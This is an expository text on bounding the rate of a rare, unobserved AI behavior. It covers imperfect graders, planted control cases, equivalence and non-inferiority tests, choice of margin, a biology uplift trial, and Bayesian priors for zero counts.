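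Researchers often correct a grader's count with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the grader's sensitivity and its specificity, which is the share of innocent trials that it leaves unflagged:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Zhang and colleagues point out that this does not help when the flagged rate is zero, because it then gives zero or a negative number for any grader better than chance. They conclude that bounding the true rate from such a result requires independent human data. That is right when the sensitivity *s* is unknown, but once human review has shown that *s* is at least, say, 0.5, the bound of 3/(*sn*) applies.

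Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that accounts for uncertainty about the grader. In one of their examples, narrowing the interval to under ten percentage points takes about 200 human-labeled replies. That width may be fine for comparing accuracy scores, but it is far too wide for a behavior that occurs less than 1% of the time. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyzes the same estimate using a large-sample approximation, which is least reliable when the count is zero.

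### Surveys that show freedom from disease

Veterinary researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A country that wants to be recognized as free of a disease tests a sample of its animals and, if it finds no infection, has to state what that result rules out. Cameron and Baldock (1998) objected in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* that most such surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Their formula allows for finite herds and for tests that miss infected animals or flag healthy ones. Stevenson explains that a survey can pass with a few positive results, up to a cut-off, because the test will flag some healthy animals.

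AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* gives the chance of at least one positive result as 1 − (1 − *s* × *P*)^*n*, where *P* is the share of animals infected, assuming a large population and no false positives. The refund test uses the same calculation, with replies instead of animals.

The European Union applies the method to a fox tapeworm that can kill people. Countries that claim to be free of it must test enough wild animals each year to have a 95% chance of detecting it if 1% of the population were infected. *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026* (Rusinà and Zancanaro, 2026) reports that Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway all met the requirements and found no infected animals. A perfect test would require 299 animals, but the assessors assume a sensitivity of 0.78, which raises the number to 383. Ireland tested 398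 foxes in 2021, which gave it a 95.6% chance of detection according to *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2022*.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

Laboratories measure sensitivity with positive controls, samples they know are positive. Finland's food authority adds 20 tapeworm eggs to a sample and tests it alongside the real samples. If the test misses the control, the laboratory repeats the whole batch. In 2025 the test found 28 of 29 controls.

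AI testers can do the same by mixing transcripts that contain known false promises in with the ordinary ones. If the grader flags 45 of 50 planted cases, the estimate of *s* is 0.9. But 50 cases leave some uncertainty, which the bound on *p* should include. One way is to divide the allowed 5% error equally between the two unknowns:

- With 2.5% error, the lower bound on *s* after 45 of 50 is 0.78.
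- With the other 2.5%, the upper bound on *sp* after 1,000 clean trials is 0.37%.
- Dividing the second by the first gives an upper bound on *p* of 0.47%, instead of 0.33%.

A grader can find every planted case and still have an *s* below 1. If it finds 50 of 50, the bound on *p* is 0.40%, and if it finds five of five, the bound is 0.77%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) likewise uses a probability distribution for the sensitivity of a grader with no recorded misses, rather than assuming the grader is perfect. Johnson, Su and colleagues (2004) applied a similar approach to planning disease surveys.

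Another common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data and measures how much the estimate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to account for both similar trials and missed cases. Its model grader had caught 61 of 70 known positives, and the analysis redrew that sensitivity along with whole groups of related items. The bootstrap works well when there are flagged cases to count, but if the data contain none, every new sample also contains none, and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about the flagged rate.

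Testers should use the same grader, with the same instructions, on the planted cases as on the real trials. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one model grader 12 versions of its instructions, and the measured rate of harmful replies from the same tested model ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

Asking the same grader repeatedly also helps little. If its misses were independent, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss a case ten times in a row only about once in 1,000. But *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

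Planted transcripts test only the grader. To test the prompts too, a developer can train a copy of the model to have the behavior and run the whole test on it. Suppose people read a large sample of the copy's conversations with customers and find that it makes false promises in 5% of them. The test should then record about 50 false promises in 1,000 messages. If it records 30, the prompts and grader together catch about 60%. Or the copy might make false promises only to customers who mention a canceled flight. If no test message mentions one, the test will record nothing, and the developer will have found a gap in the prompts.

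One trained copy represents only one version of the behavior. If a developer trains ten copies, each with a different version, and the test catches seven, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of such copies the test would catch is 39%.

### When people review the flagged cases

Often a zero is reported after a person has read the replies the grader flagged and dismissed them all as false alarms, as the UK AI Security Institute has done in some of its own evaluations. Such a review is sensible, but the reviewer can also dismiss a real case. If the grader flags 90% of real cases and the reviewer confirms 80% of those, together they catch 72%. The upper bound on the behavior's rate after 1,000 trials then rises from 0.33%, which allows only for the grader's misses, to 0.42%.

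APHIS, the animal health agency of the US Department of Agriculture, likewise warns that follow-up tests to weed out false positives reduce the sensitivity of the whole protocol, so the sample-size formula should use that lower figure. The agency cites a 2001 paper by Cannon on designing surveys around an imperfect test. For AI tests, this means that planted cases should also go through the human review, without the reviewer knowing which cases are planted.

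Readers also need to know how many flagged cases the reviewer dismissed. If the grader flagged 12 of 1,000 replies and the reviewer dismissed all 12, one of them wrongly, the correct result is one case and an upper bound of 0.47%, even if the grader missed nothing. Some cases will be hard to classify. In another batch that Zhang and colleagues describe, a first review raised 147 suspected defects. A second review, meant to refute them, confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22. Counting only confirmed cases would also drop the remaining 40, which were neither confirmed nor explicitly rejected.

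People miss cases even when they read everything. When two annotators independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one flagged 15 defects and the other flagged nine, eight of which the first had also flagged. The second annotator found only about half of the defects the first had flagged. Comparing two reviewers this way gives a rough estimate of sensitivity without planted cases, but the estimate is probably too high because both may miss the same subtle defects.

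### Why planted cases may be easier to catch

People who plant cases tend to write clear ones, often from the same definition that the grader uses. Natural cases can be fainter, which makes them harder to detect. In Norway's tapeworm tests from 2015 to 2025, the laboratory detected 93% of the samples to which it had added a whole worm, 89% of those with ten eggs and 76% of those with five. A model trained to make false promises may likewise make them more often and more bluntly than an ordinary model would.

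Tests can also miss more cases outside the laboratory. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, on a disease of cattle, gives a blood test's sensitivity as 83% under experimental conditions but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75% to 80%, so the drop is not always large. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the protocol for a survey of COVID-19 in England, lowered the assumed test sensitivity from about 70% to 65% because people would be taking their own swabs.

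Measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of planted cases. The grading model that Zhang and colleagues studied was better at catching defects visible in a single reply than defects that depended on earlier parts of the conversation. Suppose a grader catches 95% of false promises made in one reply but only 20% of those that build up over several replies. If four-fifths of the planted cases are single-reply promises, the measured sensitivity is 80%, and the bound after 1,000 clean trials is about 0.37%. But if four-fifths of the natural cases build up over several replies, the true sensitivity is 35%, and the bound should be about 0.86%.

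Nobody knows the natural mix of cases for a behavior that has never appeared. The European tapeworm assessors deal with a similar uncertainty by excluding the lowest fifth of the sensitivity values in the scientific literature and using the lowest one left, 0.78. An AI developer could measure its grader's sensitivity separately for each kind of case and use the lowest figure.

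## Comparison with a reference: equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Developers often claim only that a new model makes no more false promises than the old one or the company's human staff, rather than that it makes none. This weaker claim can be worth knowing even when the behavior is fairly common. For example, a company that already accepts false promises in 2% of its staff's replies may be content with a model that makes them at about the same rate.

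To support the claim, testers need a margin and trials of both the new model and the reference. A non-significant difference isn't enough, so they use an equivalence test. This test assumes that the two rates differ by at least the margin, rather than that they are equal, and testers check whether the data rule that out.

### Two one-sided tests

Let *d* be the new model's underlying rate minus the old model's, and let Δ be the margin. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), has two null hypotheses:

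- *d* ≤ −Δ, meaning that the new rate is lower by at least the margin.
- *d* ≥ Δ, meaning that the new rate is higher by at least the margin.

The tester checks each hypothesis at the 5% level and concludes that the rates are equivalent only if both are rejected. Suppose the old model makes 100 false promises in 10,000 trials, the new one makes 110 in 10,000, and the margin is one percentage point. The difference is 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.144 points. It lies 1.1 points (7.6 standard errors) above the lower margin and 0.9 points (6.2 standard errors) below the upper margin. Both distances exceed 1.645 standard errors, the cut-off for a one-sided test at 5%, so the tester rejects both hypotheses.

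Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference (the observed difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies inside the margins. Here the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.34 points. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate because the true difference cannot be beyond both margins at once. If it is beyond one of them, a false claim of equivalence requires wrongly rejecting the hypothesis that the difference is beyond that margin, which happens at most 5% of the time.

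TOST comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that its product delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. Regulators used to accept a non-significant difference if the study had enough power to detect a difference of 20%. One defect of this approach is that a very precise study can fail by detecting a trivial difference. In 1987 Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared it with TOST and argued for TOST. Regulators now generally require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages to lie between 80% and 125%. Daniël Lakens introduced many psychologists to the method with a practical guide in 2017, and AI researchers have since adopted it.

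If a behavior is harmful, a decrease in the new model is not a problem, so a non-inferiority test drops the first hypothesis and checks only that the upper 95% confidence bound on *d* is below the margin. Drug regulators usually ask for a 97.5% bound. A full equivalence test is better when a change in either direction would be a problem, as with a model's refusal rate.

### Four possible outcomes

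A tester can run a significance test and an equivalence test on the same data, and any combination of results can occur. The table uses a margin of one point and simple normal-approximation intervals.

| False promises, old and new model | 95% interval for the difference (points) | 90% interval (points) | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 110, in 10,000 trials each | −0.18 to 0.38 | −0.14 to 0.34 | No | Yes |
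| 100 and 140, in 10,000 trials each | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 and 300, in 10,000 trials each | 1.61 to 2.39 | 1.68 to 2.32 | Yes | No |
| 10 and 14, in 1,000 trials each | −0.55 to 1.35 | −0.40 to 1.20 | No | No |

With 140 cases against 100, the new model is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin. With 14 against 10, the observed rates are the same, but there are too few trials to conclude anything. A tester who runs only a significance test would report "no significant difference" both for this inconclusive result and for 110 against 100, which does show equivalence.

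A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin, as happened with *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean. For eight types of puzzle, the two versions differ only in the language of the text. Choi and colleagues set a margin of ten percentage points in advance and found English and Korean accuracy equivalent for all 12 models they analyzed. They also ran McNemar's test, which compares two sets of yes-or-no results on the same items, on 900 matched pairs of puzzles. Without correction for multiple tests, it showed significant differences for four models, none above 4.8 points.

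Choi and colleagues call these models "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". That is fair for a margin of ten points, but ten points is a lot. With a margin of five, the results on the full set of translated puzzles would be inconclusive for two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 5.0 and 4.8 points higher in English than in Korean.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), a study of eight models on the US law school admission test, gives an example of the inconclusive outcome. Ku compared three prompts to see whether their wording affects accuracy, with an equivalence margin of two points. On 1,037 questions from older LSATs, the overall statistical test found no significant effect for any model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their equivalence comparisons, but the two smallest models passed none of theirs. The wording may not matter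 for those two either, but the data are not enough to show it.

### Rates and zero counts

When a single rate is compared with zero, the lower hypothesis is always false because a rate cannot be negative. TOST then only requires the upper bound to lie below the margin, so 299 trials without the behavior are enough for a margin of 1%.

With two groups, zero counts can break the calculation. Suppose the old and new models each make no false promises in 100 trials. The simplest standard error for a difference between rates, known as the Wald standard error, is

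√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the observed rates. Both are zero, so the 90% interval runs from zero to zero, as the textbook interval for a single rate does. That lies inside any margin at all, so one clean trial of each model would prove them equivalent.

Newcombe's interval avoids the problem by building the interval for the difference from a Wilson interval for each rate. For 0 of 100, the 90% Wilson interval ends at 2.706/102.706, or 2.63%. Newcombe's upper limit for the difference is the observed difference plus

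√[(*u*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *l*₂)²]

where *u*₁ is the upper Wilson limit for the new model and *l*₂ is the lower one for the old model. The second term is zero here, so the upper limit is 2.63 points, and by symmetry the lower limit is −2.63. The two models are equivalent at a margin of three points but not at two. A score interval, which computes the standard error at the difference being tested instead of the observed one, gives the same limits in this case.

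These limits are slightly too narrow. If the old model's rate were zero and the new one's were 2.63%, neither would show the behavior in testing about 7% of the time, rather than 5%. A tester who needs a strict guarantee can use the upper bound on the new model's rate, because the new rate can't exceed the old one by more than the new rate itself. After 100 trials without the behavior, the exact upper bound is 2.95%, so the difference is at most 2.95 percentage points. This bound requires no trials of the old model.

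The law school study had data of this kind. Its most recent test had 77 questions, and DeepSeek-R1 answered all of them correctly under two of the three prompts. Because neither prompt produced an error, the two would have passed a Wald-based TOST for equivalence at any margin, but the exact bound on a rise in the error rate is 3.8 points. Each question on this test is worth 1.3 points, so two extra errors would exceed a two-point margin. Ku recognized that 77 questions were too few for that margin and ran the equivalence tests only on the larger set.

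### How many trials a comparison needs

If two models have the same underlying rate *p*, the number of trials per model is approximately

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

The 1.645 sets the error rate of each of the two one-sided tests at 5%. The 1.282 gives each test a 10% chance of failing when the models' true rates are equal, for a combined power of 80%. With rates near 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the formula requires about 3,360 trials per model. Non-inferiority requires only one of the two tests, so 0.842 replaces 1.282 and about 2,420 trials per model are enough.

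Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. The number also rises when the true difference is closer to the margin. If the new model's true rate is 0.3 points worse, a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin needs about 5,300 trials per model instead of 2,420. A developer who expects a slight rise in the rate should plan for the additional trials.

The formula also explains Ku's results. Testing against a two-point margin requires about 840 questions at 98% accuracy and about 10,500 at 57%. The 1,037 questions were therefore enough for the strongest models but far too few for the weakest.

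Both figures treat the two sets of answers as independent. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose each model makes false promises on 2% of prompts, and half of those prompts are the same for both. Only the prompts on which the models' results differ add to the uncertainty, so about 1,700 prompts are enough for the one-point margin.

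Running the same prompts repeatedly is not a substitute for testing more prompts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examined whether encouraging models to reason longer helps them solve puzzles that require tracking a changing state. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.2 points across 12 models, and TOST supported equivalence at a margin of five points. But the test used only the average accuracy from each of three runs per condition. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness, so the runs differed mostly because of small irregularities in the hardware and servers.

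Agreement among such runs is weak evidence of how the result would change with different puzzles. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent samples and call the equivalence claim "suggestive". They had results on 5,000 individual puzzles, which would have allowed a much better test if they had recorded which results with and without the encouragement came from the same puzzle. Recording this takes no extra work if the tester plans for it.

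### Justifying the margin

The conclusion of an equivalence test can depend on the margin. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how far ten models' answers departed from expert-approved answers. Eight models scored between 77.6% and 80.5% on this measure, and a significance test found no significant difference among them (P = 0.24). All 28 pairs of these models were equivalent at a margin of five points, but only 24 were at three points. The five-point result supports a more definite claim than the non-significant result does, and readers who need the stricter margin can see that four pairs did not meet it.

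The joint claim that all 28 pairs are equivalent needs no correction for multiple tests. If the claim is false, at least one pair truly differs by the margin or more, and that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, this reasoning does not account for the fact that Aledhari and colleagues tested these eight models together because their scores were already close.

Researchers choose margins in various ways. Choi and colleagues took their ten points from the width of the bands that define easy, medium and hard puzzles, so a difference counts as equivalent if it is narrower than one band. That is sensible for a study of puzzles but would be a poor choice for a study of harm. Guo and colleagues note that their margin of five points equals the gain they had set as the threshold for a rival explanation in another of their experiments. A real gain of just under five points would therefore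 count as equivalence.

For a harmful behavior, the margin should probably come from the number of extra cases someone would accept. If a company handles 100,000 customer messages a month and could cope with 100 more false promises, its margin is 0.1 percentage points. With rates near 2%, a non-inferiority test at that margin takes about 240,000 trials per model. If the company can't afford that many, it would do better to keep the margin, report the interval and say that the test was too small to be conclusive than to choose a wider margin to fit its budget.

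In medicine, the margin for a new drug must also be smaller than the old drug's benefit over a placebo, or a useless drug could pass. Similarly, if safety training reduced the rate of false promises from 5% to 2%, a margin of three points would let a new version pass even if it lost the whole improvement.

A relative margin, such as "no more than 20% above the old rate", works for common behaviors but not for rates near zero. If the old rate is 2%, the margin is 0.4 percentage points, and showing equivalence takes about 21,000 trials per model. If the old rate is 0.02%, the margin is 0.004 points, and it takes about 2.1 million. If the old rate is zero, the margin is also zero, and no number of trials can show equivalence.

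A fixed margin in percentage points has the opposite problem. If the old rate is 0.01%, a margin of one point lets the rate rise to 1.01%, about 100 times the old rate. A margin based on a tolerable number of cases avoids both problems, because the company can handle the same number of extra false promises whatever the old rate was.

### Small losses across versions

Developers usually compare each new model with the one before it. If the margin is half a percentage point, ten successive versions can each fall within it while the rate of the behavior rises from 1% to nearly 6%. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem in drug trials biocreep.

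A non-inferiority test is designed to pass an increase equal to the margin only 5% of the time. Smaller increases pass more often, and running more trials makes them more likely to pass. For example, if the margin is one percentage point and an update raises the rate from 2% to 2.5%, the update passes about 32% of the time with 2,420 trials per model and about 77% of the time with 10,000. Passing is the correct result, because the increase is within the margin, but the developer has then accepted a higher rate, which becomes the reference for the next comparison.

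The remedy is to compare every version with the same fixed reference. If each version must be within one point of the original model, a second rise of half a point brings the total to the margin, and that version will pass only about 5% of the time. An absolute ceiling on the rate also works when the original model is no longer available to test. Otherwise, testers should rerun the original alongside the new version, because a change of prompts or grader between two tests could hide a rise or produce a false one.

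### Poor measurement favors equivalence

A weak grader makes differences between models harder to detect. Researchers who hope to find a difference with an ordinary significance test therefore have a reason to improve the grader, but in an equivalence test a weak grader makes the desired result easier to get. Suppose the old model makes false promises in 2% of trials and the new one in 4%, but the grader catches only 40% of the false promises. The recorded rates will be about 0.8% and 1.6%. With enough trials, the new model will pass at a margin of one percentage point although its true rate is two percentage points higher. Prompts that rarely provoke the behavior have the same effect.

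In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored Korean translations of whole documents out of 100. Some documents were translated by one system, and others mixed passages from several, so names and tone could change between passages. The average scores, 86.1 for the single-system documents and 86.9 for the mixed ones, were equivalent within three points under TOST. But when raters saw matched passages of both kinds and had to pick the one by a single consistent translator, they chose correctly in 87.3% of trials.

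The documents were therefore noticeably different, but the scoring method did not detect the difference. Without the second experiment, readers might have concluded that mixing systems does no visible harm. Kim and colleagues call that experiment a positive control. A comparison of models can include one too, if the tester adds a third model known to make false promises at a higher rate and checks that the test separates it from the other two. If the test doesn't, a finding that the old and new models are equivalent is little evidence that they make false promises at similar rates.

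### A trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a prominent finding of "no significant difference" about AI. The trial addressed the fear that models might help someone without training make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

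The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759.

This was a superiority trial, designed to detect an improvement, and it had no equivalence margin. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. At the upper end, AI would roughly double the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13.5%. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out a doubling, which might worry a biosecurity official.

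Newcombe's method gives a 90% interval of −8.3 to 5.4 points for the difference between the two groups. Under a TOST applied after the fact, they would therefore count as equivalent at a margin of ten points but not at five. The ten-point margin is hard to defend, because an increase that large would raise the success rate to two and a half times its level without AI.

The trial was small for its purpose because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, a difference that about 75 people per group would detect with 90% power. Given the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% for a tripling.

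The rest of the evidence points modestly toward some benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025), although this P-value is not corrected for the number of outcomes tested. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

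In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some increase. (The upper limit for the core tasks is also 2.62.) This analysis uses far more successes than the nine in the main outcome, so it is probably the better guide to the size of the effect. It suggests that a very large effect is unlikely, but that some benefit is more likely than none and a doubling remains possible.

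According to the paper's abstract, these models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". That accurately describes what happened to these 153 people, but it is a stronger claim about the underlying effect than the intervals allow. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

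A trial designed to rule out a harmful increase would first set the margin, then choose a sample size to match. With success rates near 6%, it would need about 280 people per group to show with 80% power that AI adds less than five percentage points, and about 780 per group to show that it adds less than three. The actual trial needed eight weeks of laboratory time for each of its 153 participants, so the 1,560 participants required for the three-point margin would make it a very large undertaking.

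## Prior knowledge combined with zero cases: Bayesian posteriors

The bounds and comparisons so far use only the trials, but developers usually know something about a model before they test it. Its predecessor may have run for a year without a false promise, or a colleague may have good reasons to expect trouble. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with the trial results. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the underlying rate before the test, and ends with a posterior, the distribution after the test. Developers can then state, for example, a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 0.3%, which a confidence bound does not give. But someone has to state and defend the prior, and it matters more than usual when there are zero cases.

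### Updating a beta distribution

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability of the data at that rate, then rescales the products so that they total 1. The usual prior for a rate *p* is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density is proportional to

*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

Multiplying this by (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of *n* clean trials, adds *n* to the second exponent and leaves the first alone:

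*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* + *n* − 1)

The posterior is also a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). Its mean, *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*), is the probability that the next trial will show the behavior. The prior acts roughly like *a* + *b* earlier trials, *a* of which showed the behavior. Clean trials add only to *b*, so the tester's choice of *a* still affects this probability however long the test runs.

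The simplest choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally probable. After *n* clean trials the posterior is Beta(1, *n* + 1), and the probability that the rate exceeds some value *u* is (1 − *u*)^(*n* + 1). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)). *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives this result in a slightly more general form. The exact confidence bound has the same formula with *n* in place of *n* + 1. For 1,000 clean trials, the Bayesian bound is 0.2988% and the confidence bound is 0.2991%.

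Some software instead reports an interval that leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. After 1,000 clean trials under the uniform prior, this interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%. It excludes zero only because the method always cuts off the lowest 2.5%, so the exclusion isn't evidence that the behavior exists.

### Why the default priors disagree

Statisticians have proposed several priors that are meant to assume little about the rate of a behavior. Besides the uniform prior, the best known are the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0). *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) proposes another, Beta(1/3, 1/3). After 1,000 trials in which the behavior never appears, these priors lead to quite different posteriors.

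| Prior | 95% upper bound | Average of the posterior | Chance of 1,000 clean trials if the rate equals the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.30% | 0.10% | 5% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 0.19% | 0.05% | 15% |
| Beta(1/3, 1/3), Kerman | 0.15% | 0.03% | 23% |
| Beta(0, 0), Haldane | none | none | – |

Beta(0, 0) does not give a valid posterior when no cases are observed. The density would be proportional to (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)/*p*, which has infinite area near zero and so cannot be rescaled to total 1. A prior very close to Beta(0, 0) gives a valid posterior but absurd conclusions. Under Beta(0.001, 0.001), a single clean trial would leave a 99% probability that the rate is below one in 10,000.

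The two priors give such different bounds only because the test found no cases. If it had found 30 cases in 1,000 trials, the upper bound would be 4.04% under the uniform prior and 3.99% under the Jeffreys prior. With no cases, the uniform bound is 56% higher than the Jeffreys bound, and more trials without a case don't reduce that percentage, because both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. As Kerman explains, a count of zero provides no evidence that the rate differs from zero, so any support in the posterior for a positive rate comes from the prior.

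Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen criticized priors in which *a* or *b* is below 1, especially when either is close to zero, in *A Comparison of BayesLaplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). According to Kerman, they gave examples in which such a prior dominated the data even though it nominally counted as very few trials. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), they favored the uniform prior, which is one of only two common default priors that agree with the rule of three.

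Kerman replied that the uniform prior looks cautious only because it pulls every estimate toward 50%. If a test finds one case in 40 trials, the uniform prior gives a 73% probability that the true rate is above the observed 2.5%, while Beta(1/3, 1/3) gives 51%. After *n* trials with no cases, the probability that the rate is above 1/*n* is still 37% under the uniform prior, which Kerman considers too high, and about 10% under Beta(1/3, 1/3).

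Kerman argues for 1/3 because it splits the posterior evenly around the observed rate, but no prior can do this when the observed rate is zero. The uniform prior seems the better default for setting an upper bound on the rate of a harmful behavior. A model with a rate slightly above 0.15% would show no cases in 1,000 trials 23% of the time, and a tester using Beta(1/3, 1/3) would then report a bound below the true rate.

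Winkler and colleagues doubt that any default prior is adequate. All four of these priors are symmetric, so the three that are proper distributions give a 50% probability that the rate is above 50%. That is not a realistic belief about a drug reaction, or about false promises from a model nearly ready for release.

### A prior built from the old contrast agent

Winkler and colleagues prefer to put existing knowledge into the prior. In the example of the new contrast agent, observing no reactions in 167 patients gave an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, 12 times the old agent's 0.15%. Few radiologists would have thought such a large increase likely beforehand.

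Suppose that, before seeing the report, an expert expects the new agent's risk to be 0.15% on average and is 95% sure that it is below 0.75%, five times the old risk. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgments and has the same weight as data from about 28 patients. Updating it on the 167 patients without a reaction gives Beta(0.042, 194.96). The 95% upper bound is then 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the 167 patients alone, and the probability that the next patient has a reaction is 0.022%.

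Much of this reassurance came from the prior. Beta(0.042, 27.96) gives a 50% probability to risks below about 1.4 in a billion, which the expert never suggested. Kerman used a similar example to show that a mean and a 95th percentile do not determine the prior, because two very different beta distributions can match both. For the contrast agent, the other matching distribution is about Beta(0.224, 149), which gives an upper bound of 0.35%.

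Winkler and colleagues also varied the prior's weight from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000, while keeping its average at 0.15%. The upper bound never exceeded 0.4%, so prior knowledge supports a much lower bound than the rule of three. But 0.11% is below the old agent's risk and 0.35% is above it, so whether the new agent looks safer depends on a detail that the expert did not supply. A tester can often catch such problems by calculating the posterior for several possible results before the test and asking the expert whether each one seems reasonable.

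### When a cautious bound misleads

People report upper bounds to be cautious, but using a bound in a further calculation can lead to an error in the unsafe direction. Winkler and colleagues became interested in zero counts because of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, James Smith. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental program that screened newborns' blood for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results.

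The probability that she really had the disorder depends on how common it is (about 1 in 250,000), on the test's sensitivity (about 0.999) and on its false-positive rate *f*:

(prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × *f*]

The program had seen no false positives, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000, or 0.023%, for *f*. With that value, Casey had less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, whereas the observed rate of zero would make it certain that she had it. After consulting medical experts, Winkler and colleagues chose the prior Beta(1, 999), which they updated with the 13,000 negatives to Beta(1, 13,999). Its mean, 1 in 14,000, is the probability that any one healthy baby tests positive, and it gives Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. The upper bound, though meant to be conservative, gives only about a third of that chance.

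A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor for a rare behavior in a model. If the monitor has raised no false alarms in 13,000 harmless conversations, a developer who uses the upper bound on its false-alarm rate will find its first alarm too easy to dismiss. Winkler and colleagues advise testers to be candid rather than conservative, and to report the whole posterior so that others can use what they need for their own decisions.

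### Belief in a rate of exactly zero

Under a beta prior, the probability that the rate is exactly zero remains zero after any number of clean trials, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to any single value. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) wrote about this problem in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, after two Boeing 737 Max crashes that the press blamed on software. If the prior is uniform and the first *n* of *N* trials are clean, the probability that all *N* will be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1). For any fixed *n*, this goes to zero as *N* grows, which scientists who have seen a law of nature hold thousands of times find hard to accept.

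Harold Jeffreys, after whom the Jeffreys prior is named, proposed setting aside part of the prior for the two extreme values, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) recounts. José Bernardo later set aside probability only for perfect performance. Suppose a tester follows Bernardo and gives a 50% probability to a rate of exactly zero, then spreads the other 50% uniformly. A model with a rate of zero is certain to pass *n* trials. Under the uniform part, the chance of passing is the area under (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The posterior probability of a zero rate is therefore

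0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5/(*n* + 1)] = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

For 1,000 clean trials this is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%.

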